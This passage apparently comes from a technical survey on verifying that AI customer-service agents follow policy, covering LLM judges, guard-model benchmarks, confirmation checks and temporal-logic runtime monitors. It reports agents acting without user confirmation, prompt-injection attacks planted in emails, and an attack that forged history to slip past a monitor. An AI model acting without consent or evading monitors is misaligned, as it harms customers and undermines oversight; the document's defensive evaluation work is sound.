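precision         =  correct flags / all flags
recall            =  correct flags / all violations
false-block rate  =  wrong flags / all compliant messages
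```

Of the seven messages in the table, three are compliant and four are violations. The exact search flags five messages, three of them correctly, so its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its false-block rate is 2/3. The keyword search flags only the paraphrase and the answer to the customer's question, which are both compliant, so its precision and recall are zero.

These figures depend on what people decided about each message, and people can disagree. One annotator may accept "This fare is generally non-refundable" and another reject it. The simple percentage of agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose that two annotators each find five violations in 100 messages, but not the same five. They agree on 90 messages without agreeing on a single violation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance,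 p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is 0.90 and p_e is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05, which means agreement is slightly worse than chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If annotators get a low kappa on the refund rule, the company should rewrite the criterion before it concludes that the judge is faulty.

### Why the unflagged messages matter

Companies often validate a judge by reading what it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 messages, a reviewer reads 100 of the flagged ones, and 90 are real violations. The judge's precision is about 90 percent, and it has found about 900 violations. But this review can't measure recall, because it doesn't cover the 9,000 messages the judge didn't flag. Recall is 90 percent if those messages contain 100 violations, but only 25 percent if they contain 2,700.

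The company therefore also has to label a random sample of the unflagged messages. If the reviewer reads 300 unflagged messages and finds no violations, the true share of violations could still be as high as about 1 percent (roughly three divided by the sample size, at 95 percent confidence), or about 90 of the 9,000.

The two samples should also be weighted by each group's share of the full collection. The validation in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* covered 120 traces, chosen by whether the detector had matched them. The published figures fit a sample of 60 matched traces, all correct, and 60 unmatched traces, 23 of which did contain a mention. Recall is then 60 out of 83, or 72.3 percent, which applies to a collection where the detector matches half of all traces. If the error rates in both groups stayed the same, recall would be about 22 percent in a collection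 where the detector matched one trace in ten, and 96 percent where it matched nine in ten.

### How reliable the guard models are

DynaBench, the test set for DynaGuard, contains 543 conversations, with a median of ten rules per policy. People wrote a short description of how the agent should follow or break each policy, and language models helped turn the descriptions into dialogue. To check the labels, several annotators read 25 of the conversations. They agreed with one another on all 25 and with the label on 96 percent, which is a good result but from a small sample.

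Guards trained on fixed categories of harm did very badly on these custom rules. Hoover and colleagues report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 13.1 percent for Llama Guard 3, compared with 73.1 percent for the largest DynaGuard model and 70.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini, a general model.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models in *AdaGuard*, using DynaBench and their own test set, AdaptiveSafety. AdaptiveSafety has 1,000 records of agent behaviour, including tool calls as well as messages, and half of the records are violations. To make the models read the policy, the team varied the rules while keeping the behaviour fixed, and varied the behaviour while keeping the rules fixed. The false-block rates below are calculated from the precision, recall and class sizes they report.

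| Model | DynaBench: violations caught | DynaBench: false blocks | AdaptiveSafety: violations caught | AdaptiveSafety: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 68.9% | 9.1% | 73.0% | 44.8% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 74.9% | 21.4% | 82.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.9% | 9.1% | 93.8% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.3% | 19.6% | 65.4% | 21.2% |
| Jev | 71.9% | 5.1% | 88.2% | 23.4% |

Both trained guards did much better on the test set from their own project. On the other set, DynaGuard's false-block rate rose from 9 percent to 45 percent, and AdaGuard's from 3 percent to 21 percent. A company that chose a guard by its published accuracy could get very different results on its own policy. The models also used different interfaces, and the scores count answers in the wrong format as errors. Gemini gave 103 such answers on AdaptiveSafety.

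About half of the examples in each set are violations, which makes precision higher than it would be in most deployments. GPT-5.2's precision on DynaBench was 89 percent. If only one conversation in twenty broke a rule, about 30 percent of its flags would be correct at the same recall and false-block rate.

These scores also don't show how well a model would check the refund statement in particular. *BARRED* (2026), which trains guards for individual policies, counted 278 different rules in DynaBench. Only two had at least 20 labelled dialogues, including some violations. One of these does require a statement, a specific message the agent must send when the user repeats herself three times. DynaBench had 34 test cases for it, so the team added more labelled examples before using that rule.

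### Judges in longer conversations

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, tested judges on customer service conversations. They took guidelines from real companies, replaced some with incompatible versions, and had a simulated agent follow the altered document, so they knew which turn broke which original guideline. A judge with the original guidelines then had to find the violations. The benchmark has 318 conversations about airlines, healthcare and insurance, which average nearly 17 turns and almost four violations each.

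GPT-5 recognised 81.1 percent of the violating turns in the airline conversations and Gemini 3 Pro recognised 90.6 percent, but they judged every turn correctly in only 47.3 and 49.1 percent of conversations, respectively. Training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,400 airline examples raised the share of violating turns it recognised from 28.2 to 88.5 percent. The trained model also did well on healthcare and insurance, so it had learned more than the airline's rules.

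Judges would probably do better on ordinary violations than these results suggest, because the team searched for altered guidelines whose violations another judge missed. The scores for whole conversations are also strict, since the judge must name the guideline that governs each turn. Choosing the wrong guideline accounted for 57 percent of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns and 70 percent on violating ones. A check for only the refund statement, run just before a booking, wouldn't require the judge to choose a guideline.

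The remaining errors are closer to the refund problem. GPT-5 sometimes rejected paraphrases that the guideline allowed, and sometimes accepted behaviour that was similar but not equivalent to what the guideline required. The second kind of error accounted for 25 of its 62 errors on violating turns in the airline conversations. A judge with this weakness might accept "This fare comes with some restrictions on cancellation" even though the customer could reasonably expect a partial refund after reading it.

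Yang and colleagues also describe a case in which the judge misread an earlier turn. The agent had said it would send upload links only through the current call. When it later promised a link to "this call channel", the judge reported a violation because the guideline referred to the customer's selected channel, although the two were the same in that conversation.

### Evidence from call centres

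A program can detect that a required statement is missing by comparing the transcript with a separate record of when the statement was due. *Text-Based Detection of On-Hold Scripts in Contact Center Calls* (2024) applies this method to the phrases telephone agents must use before and after putting a customer on hold. A classifier labels each phrase in the transcript as the start of a hold, the end of one, or neither. The program then takes the time of each hold from the telephone system and looks for an opening phrase just before it. If it finds none, the agent did not follow the script. A booking call can likewise show when the refund statement was due.

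The best recent evidence on this question comes from real calls at the communications company Dialpad. Laskar and colleagues gave 22 models 2,938 yes-or-no questions about whether a human agent had carried out a step, such as verifying the caller's identity. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the most accurate, at 87.5 percent. Jev reached 87.1 percent, and the much more expensive Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 86.7 percent. The reference answers were stored company labels, and nobody had documented how people assigned them, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The accuracy figures also combine missed steps with false alarms.

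The probabilities helped identify safer verdicts. On this task and a similar one about service quality, Jev and two other decision models were right 91 to 96 percent of the time when they gave their answer a probability of at least 0.9. A company could accept those answers and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. Offering the model an "unclear" option may work less well. In another task, where callers' requests sometimes matched none of the listed categories, Jev recognised 21.5 percent of such requests, compared with 84.7 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

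Every check on a phone call also depends on the transcript. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used real transcripts with a word error rate of 11.2 percent, or about one error for every nine words. If errors were independent, a twelve-word disclosure would be transcribed perfectly only about a quarter of the time. Most errors would do little harm, but dropping the "non" from "non-refundable" reverses the meaning.

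### Statements that inform nobody

A speech system can also say the required statement too unclearly for the customer to understand, even though the transcript is correct. Checking the text cannot detect this. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) studies models that listen to the recording instead. They score the pronunciation of particular items separately from the clarity of speech, so a garbled amount can get a low score even when the rest of the sentence is easy to understand.

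In a written chat, the agent can put the statement where it is easy to miss. It might send a 400-word message about seats, meals, baggage and check-in, with "this fare is non-refundable" near the middle. All the methods above could pass this message, and they would be right by our criterion, which requires only that the agent state the fact, even if a customer wouldn't notice it.

A company can make the criterion stricter without measuring customers' attention. It could require the agent to put the refund statement in a separate message, or in the same sentence as the price, with a limit on length. A program can count the words and check the position. This still doesn't prove that the customer read the message, and a short message can also be confusing. "This fare is non-refundable, with free cancellation within 24 hours" may be accurate, but many customers would want to know which half applies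 to them.

### Inserting a fixed text

The airline could also have an ordinary program make the statement instead of the agent. When the agent prepares a booking, the program takes the fare from the booking data and sends "This fare is non-refundable. If you cancel, you will not get your $177 back." Lawyers can review the sentence once, and checking its wording requires only an exact comparison, so no language model has to decide whether a paraphrase is close enough.

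Leaving a disclosure to the model is less dependable than sending a fixed notice, which is the same every time as long as the program that sends it is running. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether current systems disclose that they are AI. Most usually did, but disclosure failed in some common uses, varied between providers, and was easy to suppress with adversarial instructions. The tests covered only single exchanges in English.

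The program still needs the right trigger and the right data. If the fare record wrongly lists a refundable ticket as non-refundable, every customer who buys one will get the same false statement. The airline also has to prepare a version of the statement in each language it supports. The inserted text must also appear in the conversation the agent sees, or the agent may repeat it or fail to understand the customer's reply.

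A generated statement can fit the conversation better than a fixed one. If the customer has just explained that her mother is ill and she may have to cancel, a good agent would connect the refund rule to that problem. The airline can keep this advantage by inserting the fixed sentence and letting the agent answer questions about it. But the agent can then contradict the sentence, as in the last row of the table at the start of this section. This can be expensive. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. The airline therefore still has to check the text of everything the agent writes about refunds, now for forbidden statements.

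## Checking that the user agreed to this transaction

Even if a customer has read that her fare is non-refundable, the policy also requires her to confirm the purchase. To verify this, a checker has to compare at least three entries in the trace: the agent's description of the transaction, the customer's reply, and the tool call. Any of six conditions can fail. The last column applies them to the Philadelphia booking, in which the agent described the morning flight, the customer answered "yes, but put me on the later flight", and the agent booked the later one.

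| Condition | What a checker has to compare | The Philadelphia booking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent showed the details | The call with earlier agent messages | Fails: the agent never described the later flight |
| The details were complete and correct | The description with the call and the tool results | Fails: the customer never saw the $177 fare or an offer of insurance |
| The agent asked whether to go ahead | The agent's message with the policy | Holds, for the morning flight |
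| The customer said yes | Her reply with the agent's question | Doubtful: she said "yes, but" |
| The yes referred to those details | Her reply with the description it answers | Fails: she asked for a different flight |
| The details stayed the same until the call | The description with the call and the current data | Fails: the price went from $142 to $177 |

A keyword search for "yes" would pass this booking, and so might an LLM judge asked only whether the customer agreed. It is better to ask the judge whether she agreed to the later flight at $177 after the agent had told her the details. Recognising that "go for it" means yes is a paraphrase problem like those in the previous section. Working out what the yes refers to is usually harder.

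### Two reservations and one yes

Suppose the customer has one reservation to Philadelphia and another to Denver, and wants a checked bag on each. The agent writes, "I'll add one bag to your Philadelphia reservation for $50, charged to your credit card. Shall I go ahead?" She says yes, and the agent adds the bag. It then adds a bag to the Denver reservation for another $50 without telling her the price or asking for her approval.

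FORGE's airline policy, published in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, would allow both calls because it requires only that a confirming message causally precede the call. FORGE records which events could have influenced which others. Each time the agent's model runs, FORGE links the output to every message in the model's input. With one customer and one agent, that input is normally the whole conversation, so an early yes counts for every later call. The causal condition matters more when several agents work in parallel, because it excludes a yes that never reached the agent making the call.

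In the airline rule, the empty brackets after "UserConfirmed" mean that the condition doesn't depend on the booking. The retail policy adds a condition that does:

```
Deny(a) :- IsWriteTool(a),
           not UserConfirmed(),
           not PreservedConfirmation(a).
```

An earlier confirmation carries over to the pending call only if the agent's proposal matched the call's arguments and concerned the same order.

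The airline rule also allows the Philadelphia booking and a booking whose fare rose after the customer agreed. It may allow a booking after she has written "actually, wait", because her earlier yes is still in the history. If the text check behind "UserConfirmed" accepts any yes, a yes to "Is this still your email address?" would count as confirmation.

The trial results are consistent with this reading. FORGE blocked 93 calls in 600 airline trials with three frontier models, none for a missing confirmation. In the retail trials it blocked 153 calls, 27 for a missing confirmation. The agents may have asked for confirmation more reliably in the airline trials, but a rule that any earlier yes can satisfy would rarely have blocked their calls even if they hadn't.

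A stricter rule also blocks calls that the customer did agree to. The agent could have written "I'll add one bag to each reservation, $100 in total. Shall I go ahead?" A single yes would then properly cover both calls, but a monitor that requires a separate yes for each would block the second. A monitor that checks only the customer's latest message would block a booking if she wrote "yes, book it" and then "will I get an email?" One of the machine-written translations of the airline policy had this fault.

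### Comparing the confirmed values with the call

The program can also use value extraction to check that the user agreed to this call. It extracts the values from the agent's last proposal and compares them with the call's arguments. In the Philadelphia case, the departure and the price differ, so the program blocks the booking. The program should also compare the proposal with the flight search results, since an agent that misread $177 as $117 might put the wrong price in both its message and its call.

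The comparison blocks some properly confirmed bookings because extraction sometimes fails. The booking call has eight arguments. If the program reads each one correctly 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right in 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent, of cases. It would then block about 15 percent of properly confirmed bookings and make the customer agree twice. The company can compare fewer arguments, perhaps only the flight, passenger, cabin, price and card, but then the agent can change any of the others without asking the customer.

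A perfect match shows that the agent wrote the right values before the customer said yes, but she may have skimmed the message or assumed that $177 included a checked bag.

Values can also change after she agrees. Suppose the fare rises from $177 to $190 while she looks for her card. To catch this, *LEANGUARD* (Sankar and colleagues) attaches a digest to each confirmation, a short code computed from the stored data the permission depends on. If that data changes, the code changes too, and the confirmation no longer matches.

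Somebody has to choose carefully which data the code covers. If it covered the number of free seats, any other customer who booked the same flight would cancel her confirmation. A time limit is simpler. For DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues require sensitive actions to have a confirmation from the last ten minutes. This would also stop an agent from acting on agreement that the customer gave an hour ago and has forgotten, but it inconveniences anyone who is slow to answer. Both kinds of expiry prevent the agent from relying on her agreement to terms that no longer apply, but neither helps her understand the terms.

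### Using each confirmation once

*LEANGUARD* marks each single-use confirmation as used before the tool runs, so the agent cannot reuse it if a booking call times out. After a timeout, the airline may or may not have made the booking, so a second call might book the flight twice. *LEANGUARD* records the call as unresolved and does not retry it automatically.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' calls, uses the same order. A reviewer issues a permit for one operation with exact arguments, and the call uses up the permit even if the tool fails. Each permit provably leads to at most one call within a task. The drawback is that the customer may have to confirm again after a technical fault she didn't cause.

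Accepting each confirmation only once would stop the second bag in the Denver case. But a single-use confirmation is no better evidence than an ordinary one that the customer understood what they were agreeing to with the first bag.

Common software for building agents often lacks these protections. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether built-in approval features tie an approval to the exact call. Of the eight cases it could measure, three passed, one passed partially and four failed. Pydantic AI, for example, runs whatever arguments are in the message history that the calling program supplies, and in CrewAI later code can change arguments that earlier code approved. In five cases, an approval worked only once during a run but could execute the action again after somebody restored the run to an earlier state, because the approval had no unique number or expiry date of its own by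 which the software could recognise it as used. Developers can add their own checks, so these results don't describe every system built with the software.

In customer service experiments by Sankar and colleagues, *LEANGUARD* stopped agents from making 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed, 180 in airline conversations, 143 in retail and 15 in telecom. The agents were five fairly small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The team has no comparable count for agents without the monitor because it couldn't check consent from the recordings.

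*LEANGUARD* is designed for a trusted screen on which the customer confirms each proposal. The benchmark has no such screen, so a separate model call simulated it, using the proposal, the dialogue and the results of completed tool calls. The exact, single-use rule therefore depended on a language model's reading of the conversation, and some of the 338 blocks may have been wrong.

Some of the recorded approvals were wrong. A judge that read only the dialogue flagged 182 calls that *LEANGUARD* had allowed, and in 71 of them it disputed a consent that the monitor had on record. The judge made errors too, but an audit found confirmation records that the simulator had generated or attached incorrectly, including one that didn't preserve the customer's payment limit. *LEANGUARD*'s proof establishes that a matching, unused record exists, but as Sankar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish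 that the record accurately reflects the conversation.

### A button outside the model's control

The airline can avoid interpreting the customer's reply by having her click a button. When the agent prepares the booking, an ordinary program displays the flight, date, passenger, card and insurance choice from the pending call, above a button labelled "Book and pay $177". The program sends exactly the values it displays, so nobody has to compare a summary with the call. A click can refer only to those values, and the agent can't click for the customer. If she types "yes, but put me on the later flight" instead, the program books nothing until the agent prepares a new form and she clicks its button.

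The click is good evidence that somebody with access to her session pressed a button beside the right details, but weaker evidence that she read them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who see too many approval prompts start to click by reflex, though it gives no data on how often. *Approve What, Exactly?* showed that a single model turn could raise 20 pending approval requests in each of the five systems that can pause for approval. The airline could ask the customer to select the departure time herself. This would give better evidence that she noticed it, but would slow every booking.

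She can also understand each form and still get a result she ruled out. Suppose she tells the agent to spend no more than $300 in total, and it prepares two bookings at $177 each. Each form is correct and she approves both, perhaps because she has lost track of the total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with a ledger that shows what the user asked for and what the pending action would complete when combined with the earlier ones. For the second booking, the form would show her $300 limit and a total of $354. When the ledger's monitor could hold back actions, it sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects.

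### Testing whether agents ask

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether agents get the user's consent. The benchmark tests agents that use a browser to do tasks on business websites, such as managing customer records. It attaches 3,057 policies to 375 tasks, and 322 of these policies concern consent. A typical one requires the agent to ask before it deletes a customer's record.

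The checker looks for a message to the user and compares it with a required template by approximate string matching, so an agent that asks clearly but in different words could fail. A simulated user approves every request so that the task can continue. The check tests whether the agent asked and whether it included any details the template requires. It can't test whether the agent would respect a refusal or notice a qualified yes, because the simulated user never gives either answer.

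The agent AgentWorkflowMemory broke consent rules 37 times, and WorkArena-Legacy did so four times. Levy and colleagues suspect that AgentWorkflowMemory, which learns from earlier runs, had learned to proceed without asking. But it also made at least partial progress on more tasks than the other agents, so it may have had more chances to break the rules. Levy and colleagues say the third agent, WebVoyager, seldom got far enough for the policies to apply. All three agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the counts are poor evidence about current agents.

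Newer benchmarks test whether an agent seeks approval when it should. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives a model an instruction, some context and one proposed call. Its 48 matched pairs of scenarios vary factors such as whether the agent can undo the action (moving a file to the trash versus deleting it permanently). Three computer science students labelled all 156 scenarios. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether the model should simply act was 0.543. People evidently disagree quite often about when an agent should ask, so a model's score depends partly on whose judgement the labels reflect.

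The airline avoids that disagreement by requiring confirmation for every booking and every listed change, but this means many prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tend to rely on AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control those guardrails.

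An agent that decides for itself when to ask can also violate the written policy. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) has models choose among continuing, asking for clarification, requesting approval and other responses. Its fixed prompt tells them to involve a person only if the action is materially risky, for instance because it is costly or hard to reverse. An agent with the same instructions might correct a misspelled passenger name without asking, since the correction is free and easy to undo, even though the airline's policy requires an explicit yes.

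## Order and timing in a trace that includes messages

Several conditions for a valid confirmation concern the order of events. The agent must list the details before the customer says yes, the yes must come before the booking, and nothing may change in between. Computer scientists have long checked such requirements in ordinary software, a practice called runtime verification.

### Events, states and verdicts

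Runtime verification checks one run of a system against a written rule, either during the run or afterwards from a recording. It treats the run as a sequence of events, such as a customer's message or a booking call. The rule, called a property, separates acceptable sequences from unacceptable ones. A monitor reads the events one at a time and, at each event, updates a small memory called its state, which determines its verdict. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, defines a monitor by five parts: the possible states, a starting state, the events it can read, a function that updates the state and a function that assigns a verdict.

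Temporal logic is a language for writing such properties. The booking rule needs two of its operators, both of which look back from the present event:

- "once q" is true if q is true now or was true at some earlier event.
- "p since q" is true if q was true at some event, possibly the present one, and p has been true at every event after that, up to and including the present one.

A monitor doesn't have to reread the conversation to evaluate them. It can compute each new value from the present event and the previous value:

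```
once q     =  q now, or (once q) at the previous event
p since q  =  q now, or [ p now and (p since q) at the previous event ]
```

Each operator therefore needs one yes-or-no value in memory, however long the customer talks.

### The booking rule as a state table

Let r be the booking under discussion. If the customer picks another flight, r remains the same booking, but its details have changed. The main rule is

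```
book(r)  implies  (not changed(r)) since confirmed(r)
```

The airline also requires a summary and an insurance question first. A yes from the customer therefore counts as confirmed(r) only if this condition is true when she gives it:

```
[ (not changed(r)) since summarised(r) ]  and  once insurance_asked(r)
```

The summary needs "since" because new details require a new summary. "Once" is enough for the insurance question because a customer who has declined insurance doesn't need to hear the offer again when she picks a later flight. If she accepts, the price changes and the agent must summarise the booking again.

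The three yes-or-no values produce only five possible states. Each cell below gives the next state, or the monitor's decision on a booking call.

| State | Agent summarises r | Agent asks about insurance | Customer says yes | Details change | Booking call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Summarised | Asked | Start | Start | Block |
| Summarised | Summarised | Ready | Summarised | Start | Block |
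| Asked | Ready | Asked | Asked | Asked | Block |
| Ready | Ready | Ready | Confirmed | Asked | Block |
| Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Asked | Allow |

The Philadelphia conversation, continued until the agent has corrected its mistakes, takes the monitor through these states:

| Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Agent describes the morning flight at $142 and asks whether to go ahead | Summarised |
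| Customer: "yes, but put me on the later flight" | Start |
| Agent calls the booking tool for the later flight | Start (call blocked) |
| Agent asks about insurance | Asked |
| Customer declines | Asked |
| Agent lists the later flight at $177 and asks whether to go ahead | Ready |
| Customer: "yes" | Confirmed |
| Agent makes the same booking call again | Call allowed |

The customer's first reply contains both a yes and a change. "Not changed since confirmed" only requires that no change came after the confirmation. If any yes counted as confirmed(r), the monitor would wrongly accept this one, because the change came at the same time. The condition on the summary prevents this. The summary came one event earlier, so the change in this reply makes the condition false and the yes doesn't count.

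Ferrando distinguishes an attempt from its effect, and notes that a monitor can treat an attempted violation as permanent. After blocking a booking once, such a monitor would keep blocking it even when the customer had properly agreed to it. A gate should instead check each call against the history that matters for it, while a separate audit record keeps the failed attempt. Once a booking succeeds, the program should close r and return to the start, so that each confirmation allows only one booking.

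Somebody also has to write the formulas. *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) describes using a language model to translate ordinary sentences into formulas about the past and then write the monitors. Cohen and Peled found that prompting the model to validate its own output improved the results significantly. A company that did this would still face the translation errors that affected the cancellation rule. For example, if the model wrote "once" where the policy needs "since", the formula would be syntactically valid but would ignore every change of flight.

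### From declared message types to free text

The state table assumes that events such as "agent asks about insurance" have already been identified. This was true in some older systems. KQML, a language that software agents used in the 1990s to exchange questions and facts, required each message to carry a label giving its type, such as asking or telling. Conversation policies for KQML (1998) specified which types of message could follow which. A program could check compliance with these policies by reading the labels, without interpreting the content.

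People who type to a chatbot don't label their messages by type. Chatbots before large language models often used a trained recogniser to sort each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as "book a flight". Later monitors, including RV4Chatbot, which Ferrando cites as earlier work, relied on these intents. The recogniser could be wrong, but the chatbot already needed the label to choose its reply, so the monitor didn't need a recogniser of its own.

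An agent built on a large language model reads and writes free text without needing labels, so one of the textual checks described earlier has to supply them. In TRAC (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a separate labeler turns the sequence of inputs and outputs into yes-or-no propositions, and a monitor then applies temporal logic to them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that assist defence staff, divides each policy clause among three monitors, one for where data and actions may reside, one for order and timing, and one for the meaning of text.

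A labelling error can last much longer than the message that caused it. If the labeller wrongly reports that the agent asked about insurance, "once" keeps that mistake in the monitor's state for the rest of the conversation. If the labeller wrongly reports a change, the agent has to summarise the booking and ask for confirmation again.

### Duties that follow an action

The booking rule depends only on what happened before the call, so a gate that holds the call can reach a definite verdict. The airline's transfer rule requires the agent to send a fixed sentence after the transfer, so a monitor can't know at the time of the transfer call whether the agent will comply.

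Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, point out that FORGE's Datalog rules can require an earlier event but not a follow-up. Their own system, ContrAgent, can require both. In its logic the transfer rule would be

```
always ( transfer implies eventually sentence_sent )
```

The monitor needs more than two verdicts for this rule. ContrAgent uses four, which separate a rule's present status from its final one:

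| | Later events can still change this | Later events cannot change this |
|---|---|---|
| Rule satisfied | Satisfied so far | Permanently satisfied |
| Rule violated | Violated so far | Permanently violated |

After the transfer call, the rule is violated so far, because the agent hasn't sent the sentence but still can. This verdict is pending, and ContrAgent doesn't block anything because of it. The rule is satisfied again if the agent sends the sentence, and the violation becomes final if the session ends without it.

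"Eventually" is too generous for the airline. The agent could send the sentence twenty messages later and still comply. Many chats also have no definite end, since customers simply close the window, and until somebody declares the session over the verdict remains pending. The rule therefore needs a deadline:

```
always ( transfer implies next sentence_sent )
```

With "next", the agent must say the sentence as its very next action, and the monitor can report anything else at once as a permanent violation. Xiao and colleagues prove that live monitoring and a later check of the complete trace find the same violations of a rule if every violation becomes permanent at some definite event and the contract's assumptions about the environment hold. The version with "next" meets the first condition if the session continues after the transfer, but the version with "eventually" doesn't.

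A deadline measured in events depends on which events are counted. In ContrAgent, only the agent's actions have a position in the trace, so "next" means the agent's next action, even if the customer writes three messages in between. Ferrando warns that discarding events changes such counts. For example, an approval can appear more recent than it is if the monitor filters out some events that followed it.

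An agent that calls the transfer tool and then stops working produces no further events. A monitor that updates only at events would never detect the missing sentence, so it also needs a clock that adds an event after, say, 30 seconds. Even then, its verdict comes after the transfer. The airline can alert somebody or have an ordinary program send the sentence, but it can't prevent the delay.

TRAC handles future duties by rewriting the rule after each event, so that the formula describes what remains to be done. After a transfer call, the rewritten formula requires the agent to send the sentence and keep following the original rule. This makes the outstanding duty easy to show to a reviewer or return to the agent.

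If the agent plans all its calls in advance, a program can check follow-up duties before any of them run. *CaMeLoT* (2026) does this for agents that write their plan as a short program. A model checker explores every path through the plan and looks for any that break a rule. In one test, the agent acted as a security analyst, and one rule required it to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it created. The model checker rejected all seven plans that the team had altered to break a rule. A simplified version of CaMeL, an earlier system that judges calls one at a time, rejected one. The team deliberately chose rules that CaMeL could not express, so the comparison shows which rules CaMeLoT's logic can express, not how often agents make such mistakes. CaMeLoT would be hard to use with the airline's agent, whose next step depends on the customer's answers.

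### What monitors found in recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues used a richer language, metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means that a formula can include a time window, such as "once in the last 24 hours". "First-order" means that it can refer to particular objects, as our rule does with r. They divide policies into four classes by what a monitor must know. The airline examples in the table are ours.

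| Class | The verdict depends on | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The current call alone | No more than five passengers |
| Relational | Data from earlier in the trace | The card appeared in the customer's profile |
| Metric | How long ago something happened | The confirmation is at most ten minutes old |
| Content-semantic | The meaning of free text | The agent asked about insurance |

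Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data or sending money. They ran the rules on recordings from two collections of attacks. AgentDojo contains runs in which an attacker has planted instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and the harmful step in 71.8 percent of the STAC chains. They also flagged 29.3 percent of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. The researchers consider that rate too high for a gate but acceptable for choosing runs that a person should review.

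Four monitoring programs, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. This is good evidence that the programs applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules were the right ones.

These figures also provide little evidence about the value of temporal logic. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so "once approved" was always false and the rules flagged every action of the risky types. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts.

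A relational rule for bank transfers gave more informative results. It flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the structured account data earlier in the run. It flagged 24 percent of harmless banking runs, compared with 44 percent for the general rule on payments, and still flagged 70 percent of successful attacks, down from 79.2 percent. The percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, but in 700 harmless runs pooled from many models, the relational rule removed 75 false alarms.

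An attacker can also write into the history that such a rule relies on. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that presented the attacker as a known recipient, 94 percent of the flagged banking runs passed. They stopped this attack, with no loss of detection, by accepting a recipient only from the answer to a lookup the agent had made. Confirmations need similar protection. Ferrando observes that a model saying an action is approved is not evidence of approval, so the labeler should produce confirmed(r) only from a message the customer sent.

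The recordings have no timestamps, so the team tested metric rules, which set time limits, on logs it wrote itself. In one of these logs, the monitor allowed a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the language can express a time limit, but not that such limits catch real attacks.

Kekatos and colleagues place the content-semantic class of harm outside structural monitoring, which checks the type, data and order of events but not the meaning of text. About 29 percent of the STAC cases involve this kind of harm. When the monitor flags these cases, it does so only because of the action that delivers the text. R-Judge, a third collection, contains many more such cases, including misinformation, unsafe advice and leaks of private information. The general rules flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records in R-Judge, and 16.3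 percent of the safe ones.

The summary and the insurance question also belong to this class. A temporal monitor can check whether the question came before the yes, but something else has to determine whether a given sentence asks that question.

### Approvals in customer service recordings

The attack collections may be the wrong place to study confirmation. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, so the user has no later turn to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues therefore searched 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark with the fictional airline. Agents in τ-bench must ask before they change data, and in 52.5 percent of the conversations the user gave explicit permission before a call that changed data. The figure for STAC, counting permission before the harmful step, was 0.6 percent.

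Customer service recordings thus contain events whose order a temporal monitor can check, but the results depend heavily on how those events are labeled. About 88.7 percent of the conversations contained a mutating call, and roughly 41 percent of those had no permission that the search recognised. In some of them the agent probably skipped the confirmation, since the recordings come from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which are old models. In others the user may have agreed in words that the search missed. The count includes both kinds, and a gate that used this search as its labeler would have blocked both.

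### How enforcement systems treat messages

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces order while the agent is still writing its tool call. A developer writes rules with operators such as "before" and "after". One rule for the retail agent requires it to find the user's identity by email before it looks up an order, and requires that this user own the order. When the agent proposes a call, a solver checks whether adding it to the trace would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate another call, up to a set number of attempts.

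Kamath and colleagues report these results for two commercial models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Conformance measures how well the agents kept to the tool-use policies, and utility is the share of tasks they completed while complying.

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
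| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

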